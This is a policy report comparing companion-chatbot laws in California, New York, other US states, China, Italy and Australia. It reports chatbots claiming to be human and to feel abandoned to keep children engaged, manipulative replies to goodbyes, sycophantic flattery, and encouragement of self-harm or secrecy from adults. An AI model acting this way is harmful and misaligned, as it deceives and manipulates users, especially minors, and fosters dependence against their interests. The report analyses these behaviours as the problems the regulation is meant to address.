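In the same week that he signed SB 243, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful behaviour. The behaviour listed in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) included encouraging self-harm, engaging in sexual exchanges, offering therapy without a professional's direct supervision, and putting a child's beliefs or wishes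 ahead of accuracy or safety.

Newsom called such behaviour abhorrent but said the restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. He wanted teenagers to learn to use AI safely, and promised to work on another bill. Lima-Strong (2025) reports in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* that technology trade groups had made the same argument in advertisements, articles and letters. Two of these groups came to support SB 243 as the milder alternative, while Common Sense Media withdrew its support because it thought legislators had weakened the bill.

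The trade groups' best example was a general-purpose assistant that gives a teenager sensible tips on losing weight without knowing that the teenager has an eating disorder. Under AB 1064, the company could have been liable for offering a chatbot capable of such a reply.

Newsom's reading of the bill was plausible. A language model that refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000 is still foreseeably capable of granting it, and no developer can prove that a model will never do so. Bauer-Kahan said her bill would have allowed educational tools and other safe uses. She may have intended that, but a cautious company could have concluded that it could safely offer only a scripted chatbot.

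### New York's twelve forbidden features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's second law on 28 October 2026. Its supporters were worried about emotional manipulation as well as sexual content and suicide. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general had written to AI companies about parents' reports of chatbots that claimed to be human and to feel abandoned in order to get children to spend more time with them.

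The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. The table shows them beside the nearest provisions of Senate Bill 1119, the law California passed the same year.

| What New York forbids | Nearest provision in California's SB 1119 |
|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is a human or living person or character, or feels human emotions | No claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion |
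| Stating or implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a position of authority | No romantic interest; no claiming to understand the child through a special relationship |
| Presenting replies as personal opinions or emotional appeals | No requests for gifts or purchases to keep the relationship going |
| Flattery or sycophancy | No excessive praise or flattery |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's emotions | None |
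| Using health or other personal information from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | Memory between conversations generally off unless a parent turns it on |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot being a machine without feelings | Regular notices that the chatbot is AI |
| Any other feature that the attorney general identifies in regulations as simulating companionship or deceiving minors | None |
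| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol misuse | No encouraging these |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional or adult help | No discouraging the child from telling a suitable adult; no encouraging concealment |
| Putting user engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails | No discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return often |
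| Sexually explicit material | No obscene or sexual abuse material |

The law bans certain chatbot features for minors, and a 15-year-old in New York may use any chatbot that lacks them. Some early accounts described it as a ban on companion chatbots for minors, including a New York State Senate press release about the bill, *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026).

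The effect depends on the product. ChatGPT could still be useful to a teenager if it answered questions in an impersonal style, but Replika would have little left to offer, because its appeal is a character that seems to care. The law might also prevent some harmless uses. For example, a general-purpose assistant could not play Napoleon in a history lesson or a waiter in a French lesson, because it is not allowed to suggest that it is a human character, even a fictional one.

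*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reports that the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy data it collected unlawfully and any model trained on that data. The law does not give children or parents the right to sue.

The law takes effect nine weeks after Hochul signed it, which gives companies little time to prepare. A company violates it if a forbidden feature appears "at any point" in a conversation. On a strict reading, one flattering sentence to a known minor would be a violation, no matter how hard the company had tried to prevent it.

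### California's audits and right to sue

SB 1119 was the follow-up Newsom had promised. It is known as Adam's Law, evidently after Adam Raine. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) traces much of the bill to a ballot measure that Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed in early 2026. They dropped the measure after child safety groups and others objected to its contents and to OpenAI's role in writing it. Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September.

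The law requires companies to take "reasonable measures" to prevent harmful behaviour by their chatbots, whereas AB 1064 would have required the chatbots to be incapable of it. A company that tested its model thoroughly and corrected faults could therefore comply even if the model occasionally flattered a child. One behaviour companies must try to prevent is encouraging a child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. This is the most direct rule on emotional dependence in either state.

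According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a child's account must also start with notifications off and limits of one hour per session and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Memory between conversations must be off by default for children under 16, though a parent can turn it on. A company may leave memory on for 16- and 17-year-olds if it has effective controls to stop its safety measures from deteriorating, such as limits on long conversations. This clause seems to address the weakness OpenAI admitted on the day the Raines sued.

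There is little evidence for these particular limits. No experiment has established that two hours a day is safe for a teenager, or that one hour at a time is better than two. Milton and colleagues' survey of young adults suggests that frequent short visits are a better warning sign of dependence than long sessions. If so, turning off notifications may do more good than limiting sessions. The rule against discouraging breaks has better support, because De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people chatting. The rule would probably cover a chatbot that promised to tell a child one more thing, as well as one that tried to make the child feel guilty for leaving.

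Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. An independent auditor must check the operator's compliance by 2029 and every two years after that. The operator must publish a summary of the audit report. The full report stays confidential, but the attorney general can demand it if there is good reason.

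Companies with annual revenue below $500 million need no audit until 2032. This probably exempts most specialised companion apps, including Character.AI if it survives bankruptcy, but not OpenAI or Google. Start-ups avoid an expensive process, but some of the most worrying products came from small companies.

A child who suffers actual harm from certain violations can sue for damages, as can a parent on the child's behalf. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that none of the other AI and privacy bills it reviewed from that session gave individuals such a right. A family in the Raines' position would still have to connect the harm to the violation. But it could point to a specific duty, such as ensuring that a chatbot does not discourage a child from confiding in an adult, instead of arguing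 from general principles that the design was defective.

SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap in California's protection of minors. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, apparently from 1 January 2027, but most of the duties that replace them begin only on 1 July. For six months, neither law would require operators to remind children to take breaks or to prevent sexually explicit images. Other laws would still apply, and a sensible company would keep its existing safeguards.

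### Whether the laws cover ChatGPT

A 16-year-old might tell a general-purpose assistant that she is dreading her exams and, the next evening, get an unprompted message that refers back to this and asks how she is feeling. Not all legislators had such a product in mind when they defined companion chatbots.

New York's 2025 law might not apply. The assistant did all three things in the law's definition, but its maker could object, as it could under Oregon's and Georgia's similar laws, that it did not design the assistant to simulate a relationship. It could add that it markets the assistant mainly for research and work. The marketing would matter, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection points out that OpenAI's chief executive promoted ChatGPT as able to "act like a friend". The assistant would not meet the definition if it waited for her to bring up the exams.

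An AI assistant probably counts as a companion chatbot in California because it can meet a user's social needs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection takes this view of ChatGPT and Gemini, citing their emotional language and memory of earlier chats. Before Newsom signed SB 243, law firm Crowell's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that the bill could cover a business tool if people could also use it for companionship.

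New York's 2026 law most clearly covers general-purpose chatbots. It applies to any generative AI system that people can talk to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", whether or not it remembers them. Assistants for research or technical help are exempt only if they cannot discuss anything else, so ChatGPT would not qualify but a program that answers only algebra questions would.

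From January, the assistant could still explain anxiety to the girl and suggest a breathing exercise, but it could not bring up her exam worries from the day before or tell her it was proud of her. These restrictions would probably make her less likely to become attached to it.

The same rule could make the assistant less safe. If she had mentioned suicide the day before, New York's limit on old information might stop the assistant from taking that into account. California avoids this problem by letting a chatbot remember what it needs to keep a child safe. New York's attorney general could perhaps clarify in regulations that safety software may do the same.

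### Connecticut, Colorado and other states

Connecticut has adopted the kind of standard that Newsom rejected. According to Tobey and colleagues, its law, which takes effect in 2027, forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if it is reasonably foreseeable that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. These include offering mental health services, with narrow exceptions. If companies in Connecticut respond by shutting minors out, Newsom was probably right to fear the same result from AB 1064. If they adapt their products instead, his veto may have been unnecessary.

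Most of the laws that Tobey and colleagues reviewed protect minors only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. Colorado also requires companies to make a commercially reasonable effort to estimate users' ages, which addresses the problem of companies that avoid learning them. Georgia imposes a similar duty, but only where it is proportionate to the risk that a minor could reach sexually explicit features. Colorado's attorney general proposed rules in August 2026 that may affect how the state enforces its law.

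Washington's law requires companies to stop their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human, whatever the user's age, while several other states forbid this only when the user is a minor.

### Free speech

The First Amendment limits a state's power to restrict speech based on its content. In a letter asking Newsom to veto AB 1064, NetChoice (2025), a trade group for internet companies, objected that the bill would have required chatbots to "prioritize factual accuracy". To enforce that requirement, the state would have to decide what was true. SB 1119 does not include it.

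The Assembly committee's staff argue that a chatbot's output may not deserve the protection given to human speech, because no person chose the words. They cite a 2024 Supreme Court case in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the link between an AI's output and a human's right to speak may weaken as the system makes more of its own choices. They add that an adult who said most of the forbidden things to a child would face criminal or civil liability.

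That argument is persuasive for sexual messages and encouragement to self-harm. It is much weaker for flattery and personal opinions, which adults offer children every day, so New York's law is more open to legal challenge than California's. Companies could also argue that they do choose how their chatbots speak, since OpenAI and Anthropic publish detailed descriptions of the character they want their models to have. Even if a chatbot has no rights, its users may have a right to receive its output.

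### Age checks and privacy

Rules that apply only to minors require companies to find out who is a minor, which can mean collecting information about everyone. New York's 2026 law bars an operator from providing the features forbidden for minors to any user until it has used an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. An adult who wants a chatbot with a personality will therefore have to go through an age check. The operator can accept a user's statement that they are under 18, but it cannot rely on a user's word that they are an adult.

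The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* opposed an earlier version of the bill, arguing that its age checks contradicted its "actual knowledge" standard. In the final text, the two are fairly consistent. A company breaks the law if it gives the features to someone it knows is a minor or to someone whose age it has not checked, so it gains nothing by not checking ages.

The law reduces the risk to privacy by requiring operators to offer more than one verification method, at least one of which must either work without a government identity document or keep the user anonymous to the operator. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that operators must also delete the information immediately after the check, with some legal exceptions. Users still have to trust companies to delete it, which may deter someone who wants to ask about an abusive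 partner or a drug problem.

California relies first on an age signal from the user's phone or computer. Under another state law, a parent who sets up a device for a child can enter the child's age, and the device then tells apps only the child's age group. This reveals much less than a selfie or passport, but it fails if the parent enters the wrong age or the child borrows an adult's phone. A company can also avoid determining ages by applying the protections for children to everyone.

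### Isolated teenagers

The strictest rules may take something valuable from teenagers who have nobody else to confide in. In RAND's survey, most of the young people who had turned to a chatbot when upset had not told anyone. A chatbot that is not allowed to remember their troubles or ask how they feel will be a worse companion, and some teenagers may stop using it. NetChoice warned that companies would respond to AB 1064 by withdrawing products for children, including some that support mental health.

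Supporters can reply that the laws still allow the most useful kinds of help. SB 1119 expressly allows chatbots to give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying, and two hours a day is a long time to talk to one. But a teenager who needs help because of their parents may be unable to link a parent's account, and could not change the limits.

Neither side has much evidence about teenagers. The closest evidence is the trial in which a chatbot did not reduce first-semester students' loneliness, and those students were not especially isolated. A state could learn a good deal by surveying lonely teenagers before and after its law takes effect, but neither New York's nor California's law requires this.

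### Vague terms

New York's law does not define flattery or sycophancy. When a chatbot tells a pupil "good question", the remark may be flattery or just politeness. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) quotes Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, asking "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". To avoid a $25,000 penalty, a company may make its chatbot colder than the law requires.

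Precise definitions can also be hard to apply. An earlier draft of SB 1119 defined sycophancy as validating users with the main purpose or effect of increasing engagement, which would have been difficult to prove from a conversation. The final version refers to praise that is out of proportion to its context. A court must still judge what is disproportionate, but it can do so by reading the transcript.

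The laws may need to be somewhat broad, because users in trials became more attached to chatbots that made moderate attempts at a relationship than to the most effusive ones. New York's rules on unprompted emotional questions and implied relationships cover these milder designs, but they also cover some harmless conversation.

### Why adults have less protection

Even in states with companion chatbot laws, adults are usually entitled to little more than a notice that the chatbot is AI and a referral in a crisis. The notice probably does little to prevent dependence, since research quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggests that users often know a chatbot is not a person and still find the relationship meaningful.

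Part of the reason is that courts have long allowed states to protect children from things adults may choose for themselves, and few legislators want to vote against a child safety bill. Teenagers' deaths also did much to bring about these laws. Senator Padilla's office presents SB 1119 mainly as protection for children and their families.

There is also a principled reason to treat children differently from adults, which is that a 13-year-old is less able to judge the risk. An adult may reasonably decide that a chatbot's company is worth some dependence, as many of GPT-4o's users did, and a state would need stronger evidence of harm than anyone has yet produced to justify overruling that decision.

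Adults can become dependent on chatbots too. Joe Ceccanti was 48, and most of the research on dependence concerns adults. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, asked California to apply SB 1119 to all users. Extending every rule to adults would be hard to justify, since few would accept a two-hour limit that only their parents could change. The rules that stop chatbots from claiming to feel emotions, discouraging breaks or asking for money to maintain a relationship are easier to defend for adults, because they restrict manipulation and still leave people free to have a companion.

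### The federal government

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they test, monitor and make money from chatbots that act as companions. They were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the inquiry does not itself restrict any product. Its similar study of social media and video companies took almost four years, and at that pace a report on chatbots would not appear until 2029.

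The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would ban AI companions for minors, which some people wrongly thought New York had done. It would also require chatbot companies to verify users' ages and make it a crime to offer minors chatbots that solicit sexual conduct or encourage suicide. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in October 2025. Congress had not enacted it a year later, when Hochul signed New York's law, and Levy reported then that Congress was doing little to regulate AI.

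In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, the order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked officials to draft legislation that would override them. In September 2026 leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed a federal approach based on self-regulation, according to WilmerHale, but California and New York still passed their stricter laws.

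The order exempted child safety laws from the legislation it called for, though not from court challenges. If Congress overrode state laws on those terms, the rules for minors would probably survive, but adults could lose the disclosures and crisis protocols that some states now require.

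## China's rules on emotional dependence, and action in Italy and Australia

American states mostly let adults decide how much to rely on a chatbot, but China regulates emotional dependence in users of any age. On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures on humanlike AI interaction services, which took effect on 15 July. Italy and Australia have acted on narrower grounds. Italy used data protection law against Replika's maker, and Australia requires chatbot companies to keep harmful material from children.

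### What the Measures require

The Measures cover AI services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating and offer the public in China sustained emotional interaction. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation, lists care, companionship and support as examples of such interaction. Customer service, factual questions, work assistance, education and research are exempt only if they involve no sustained emotional interaction. A general-purpose assistant that is exempt when it drafts letters may therefore be covered when a user regularly confides in it.

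Lawyers disagree on whether foreign companies must comply. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) considers it unlikely. In *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, 贾 and 龙 (2026) write that similar wording in the draft could cover services offered from abroad.

Several of the duties concern design. Providers may not pander excessively to users, induce emotional dependence that damages their real relationships, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. They may not make replacing human company a goal of the service. When a user asks to leave, the provider must end the conversation promptly. This would rule out the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues found in American apps.

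Providers must also monitor users. If a provider finds signs of excessive dependence, it must display a prominent reminder that the replies come from AI. After every two hours of continuous use, it must remind all users to watch the time. If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If a user is clearly about to attempt suicide or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly tell the user's guardian or emergency contact. Providers must ask for these contacts at registration, whereas ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature is optional.

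Nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or virtual relative. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other service the Measures cover. Providers must identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits and reminders of reality. In this mode, guardians can receive safety alerts, see a summary of the minor's use, block characters and limit spending.

Users can copy or delete their chat histories. Unless the law provides otherwise, a company needs clear consent to pass conversations to anyone else, and separate consent to train models on the sensitive personal information in them.

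A provider must submit a safety assessment to the provincial regulator before launching a service, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check for the assessment and refuse or remove apps that break the rules. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) and applies only when a violation harms someone's life or health. For a large company, an order to suspend the service is a much greater threat than the fine.

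### How the draft changed

The CAC had published a draft on 27 December 2025, cited here under the regulator's Chinese name (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025). The table compares the draft with the final text. Article numbers are in brackets.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any humanlike emotional interaction (2) | Only sustained emotional interaction, with listed exclusions (2) |
| Inducing dependence | Not allowed as a design goal (9) | Not allowed as a goal (10) and expressly prohibited as conduct (8) |
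| Detecting dependence | Providers must assess users' emotions and degree of dependence (11) | Providers must be able to warn of excessive dependence (10) and must respond when they discover it (18) |
| Stated suicidal intent | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider alerts a guardian or contact (11) | The provider intervenes, for example by offering help, and alerts a guardian or contact (13) |
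| Emergency contacts | Required from minors and older people (11) | Required from users generally (12) |
| Minors | Emotional companionship allowed with a guardian's consent (12) | No virtual intimate relationships; consent for other services under 14 (14) |
| Older people | No imitation of their relatives (13) | Guidance and risk warnings, without that ban (15) |
| Training on conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data (15) | Separate consent for sensitive personal information only (16) |
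| Two hours of continuous use | A pop-up telling the user to pause (17) | A reminder to watch the time, in the chat or a pop-up (18) |
| Serious safety risks | Restrict or suspend the user concerned and report to the authorities (23) | Restrict or suspend the risky service; no duty to report in this article (24) |
| Penalties | Warnings, correction orders and suspension (29) | The same, plus fines (30) |

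The final Measures are stricter about minors and about inducing dependence, but they require less of providers in a crisis. Providers must still intervene when someone is suicidal, but the Measures no longer require a human to take over. An automated reply that offers help, followed by a message to the emergency contact, might be enough.

The regulator has explained more clearly why it wanted rules than why it changed them. According to the Chinese newspaper report *告别“赛博恋人”？* (程, 2026), a CAC official said humanlike services had great potential in caring for children and older people but also endangered minors, information security and users' lives. These reasons do not explain why the regulator removed the human takeover from the Measures.

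Critics had given reasons for several of the changes. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) pointed out that almost all chatbots imitate human traits and can discuss feelings when prompted, so the draft might have covered nearly every chatbot. They expected the CAC to soften the rule on training data, because almost every Chinese AI company trains its models on conversations and existing standards required only a way to opt out.

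They also called human takeover logistically complicated. If Doubao's 345 million monthly users showed suicidal intent at the rate OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT users, a person would have needed to step in for about half a million of them. Singer and Sheehan also cite Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law, who objected that a stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could make the crisis worse. The final text addresses these objections, but that does not prove they were the regulator's reasons.

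### How a provider is supposed to recognise dependence

The Measures do not define emotional dependence or set a threshold for it. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, considers this the hardest part of putting them into practice. In *拟人化互动服务之变*, another Chinese news report (冯, 2026), she says companies have no measurable standard for when a chatbot is encouraging addiction or when a user's emotions require human help.

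A technical standard could fill the gap, and by February 2026 the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards had invited proposals for one. In late July, Fan Kefeng, deputy director of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, was still calling for supporting standards, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026).

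Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar on the committee, to count a conversation as emotional interaction if it meets two of three conditions: the system recognises the user's emotions, the result affects its replies, and it responds in a structured, empathetic style. An assistant that detected a user's despair and responded more gently would already meet the first two, so a safety feature could bring it under the rules. The test would also determine only whether the Measures cover a conversation, not whether the user is dependent.

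Legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, object that the Measures base special protection only on age, which leaves out adults with mental illness or intellectual disabilities. They want providers to use questionnaires and behavioural signs to assess users before giving them access to a highly immersive feature, and to reassess them if their behaviour changes. They compare this to the checks financial firms make before selling someone a risky investment. A high-risk user might get shorter sessions or fewer features, and could ask a human to review the result.

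This could identify some people whom an age limit would miss. But users might have to disclose a psychiatric history to a companion app, or let the company infer one. The scholars acknowledge the danger and would forbid companies to use the results for advertising or pricing. Someone who wanted the feature could also easily give reassuring answers.

Time spent is easier to measure but less informative. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) describes Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who has spoken to her smart speaker every day for two years, asking about the weather and what to wear. She might never reach two hours of continuous use. Her habit may be harmless, or she may badly need the voice that answers her, and her usage log could look the same either way. To tell the difference, a provider would have to ask her or analyse what she says.

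A company might avoid looking for problems, since several duties begin only when it discovers one. The Measures limit this by requiring companies to be able to warn of dependence and to identify safety risks promptly. Regulators may still find it hard to check how well a company does this. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* points out that the mandatory safety assessment covers time spent and crisis response but has no separate category for emotional dependence.

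### What companies and users did

China's largest assistants lost their custom characters before or around the deadline. Users could give these "agents" a name, a personality and a voice. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance announced on 3 July that it would remove them from Doubao on 15 July, and Alibaba set the same date for Qwen. All three companies kept their general-purpose assistants.

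The Measures did not order these closures. Zhang told 冯 that the companies could not check whether each of the many characters had turned into a companion, so they closed the whole feature to be safe. Tian Feng, who heads an AI research institute, said the companies feared unlimited responsibility for reviewing what users had created. Shanghai's regulator had already removed 14,000 agents that broke the rules.

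Some users grieved, as users of Replika and GPT-4o had. Just Security reported that people on the social platform Rednote mourned characters modelled on dead relatives or partners, and that others were angry at losing a companion they had talked to daily for two years. Some parents were relieved. The CAC had dropped its proposed ban on imitating older users' relatives, but people still lost such characters because the companies removed everything. Doubao gave 12 days' notice and let users view their data until 15 October. The Measures require advance notice where possible but do not specify how much.

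ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its own companion app, so some people may have moved from a general-purpose assistant to a product built around attachment. Maoxiang's mode for minors offered only a physics teacher, an English teacher, a homework helper and a classical Chinese tutor. But the app's privacy policy of 15 July stated only that the company "may" verify ages, and it left users or guardians to turn the mode on unless a user admitted to being a minor. Just Security notes that minors can also register with an adult's phone or identity number.

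冯 found that smaller companies responded unevenly. A local regulator had told EchoMe to withdraw from app stores after reporters exposed its weak protection of minors, and it had not returned by 21 July. MoMood limited under-18s to practising English or learning about managing emotions. Another app, Miaowu Xiaoshouji, introduced identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including a 16-year-old girl. On 20 July the CAC publicised a campaign against suggestive AI characters.

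These early reactions show that the Measures changed products quickly, but it is not known whether people became less dependent. Chen and colleagues' Chinese interviewees had most often bonded with Doubao and DeepSeek, and Doubao will still answer someone who confides in it every night. Zhang says a tool that secretly adds emotional memory and becomes a companion would break the rules, but such a change may be gradual and hard to spot.

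### Protecting adults and watching them

The case for including adults is that a chatbot can harm someone without mentioning suicide or pretending to be human. Just Security argues that companies should not be free to exploit adults' dependence either, and urges the United States to regulate dependence as a risk in its own right. Older people are an obvious concern in China, where 323 million people are 60 or over and more than half of them live without their children.

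The evidence for intervening is weaker than the argument for it. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. That is worrying, but the survey does not cover adults or show that AI caused the preference. Among adults, Folk and Dunn's year-long survey found only a small link between chatbot use and later isolation.

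Governments also differ on what adults may choose. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026) that American law treats an artificial relationship as the user's own decision and intervenes mainly in extreme cases, while China treats users as vulnerable and tries to protect their ties to other people. Xin also said in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) that China's approach still leaves open how to balance autonomy and protection.

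Detecting dependence reduces users' privacy even if the software works perfectly. The company must analyse how often people return, what they confide and how their moods change, and link this to an account that holds their age and an emergency contact. Some people may also hide suicidal thoughts, as some therapy clients do, if they expect the company to call a relative.

In China, the state may also gain access to what the company learns. The final Measures improved on the draft by removing the duty to report users who present serious safety risks. But they require companies to keep logs, and the Ministry of Public Security, which helped issue the Measures, also helps enforce them. China's Cybersecurity Law separately requires companies to assist the police.

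The same article that prohibits emotional manipulation also forbids content that incites subversion, promotes "historical nihilism" (the Communist Party's term for accounts of history it rejects) or violates socialist core values. A woman whose brother died in the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown could not expect her chatbot to discuss his death honestly. These political restrictions do nothing to reduce dependence, and they make the chatbot worse at responding to some of the people who most need to talk.

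Another country could adopt the design rules without the monitoring or the censorship. An inspector can pose as a user to check whether a chatbot lets people leave, flatters them excessively or discourages them from seeing friends, so nobody has to read real users' conversations. But a company can't carry out the duties to find dependent users and alert their contacts without monitoring all its users.

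### Italy's action against Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against Replika three years before China issued its rules. On 2 February 2023 it ordered Luka, the American company behind the app, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante used its emergency powers under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Replika had no real age check and gave replies unsuitable for children. The authority also warned that an app designed to influence users' moods could increase the risks for people who were still developing or emotionally fragile.

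The legal argument was that a company needs a lawful basis for using personal information, and Luka could not rely on a contract with children too young to make one. In June 2023 the Garante suspended its order on condition that Luka improved its age checks and privacy information.

In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) cites the fine as a sign of stricter European enforcement. It is well over a hundred times the maximum fine under China's Measures. The Garante found that Luka had informed users poorly and that, when the order was issued, it had no age verification and had not identified a proper legal basis for processing personal data. The Garante also considered Luka's later age checks inadequate, ordered the company to correct the remaining faults, and opened a separate inquiry into how it trained its model.

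Data protection law let Italy act quickly without a law on chatbots, but it is poorly suited to addressing dependence in adults. A company could verify ages, explain its use of data clearly and still design a companion that makes people emotionally dependent. The 2023 order, which led Replika to remove erotic role-play for everyone, also affected adults and users in other countries.

From 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. 段 and colleagues report that some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as high-risk, which would bring much heavier duties.

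### Australia's online-safety codes

Australia regulates companion chatbots through industry codes under its Online Safety Act 2021. Industry groups draft the codes, which become enforceable when the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, registers them. In September 2025 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, registered a set of codes that covers companion chatbots, and it took effect on 9 March 2026.

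Companies must assess the risk that their chatbots will expose children to sexual material or to content that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Where the risk is high, they must prevent that exposure, including by checking users' ages. Letting users tick a box to say they are 18 is not enough. Adults who pass the check can still use the service. Companies that don't comply can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

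In October 2025, before these codes took effect, Inman Grant used another power under the same Act to make the companies behind Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI explain how they protected children from sexual conversations and encouragement to self-harm. The notices did not restrict the chatbots, but a company that refused to answer risked daily fines.

The Australian codes focus more on what a chatbot exposes a child to than on how attached the child becomes. A companion chatbot that avoided sex and self-harm could probably comply even if it told a lonely 14-year-old every evening how much it had missed her. China would forbid the same chatbot if it posed as her boyfriend. For adults, the codes contain no equivalent of China's ban on inducing emotional dependence.
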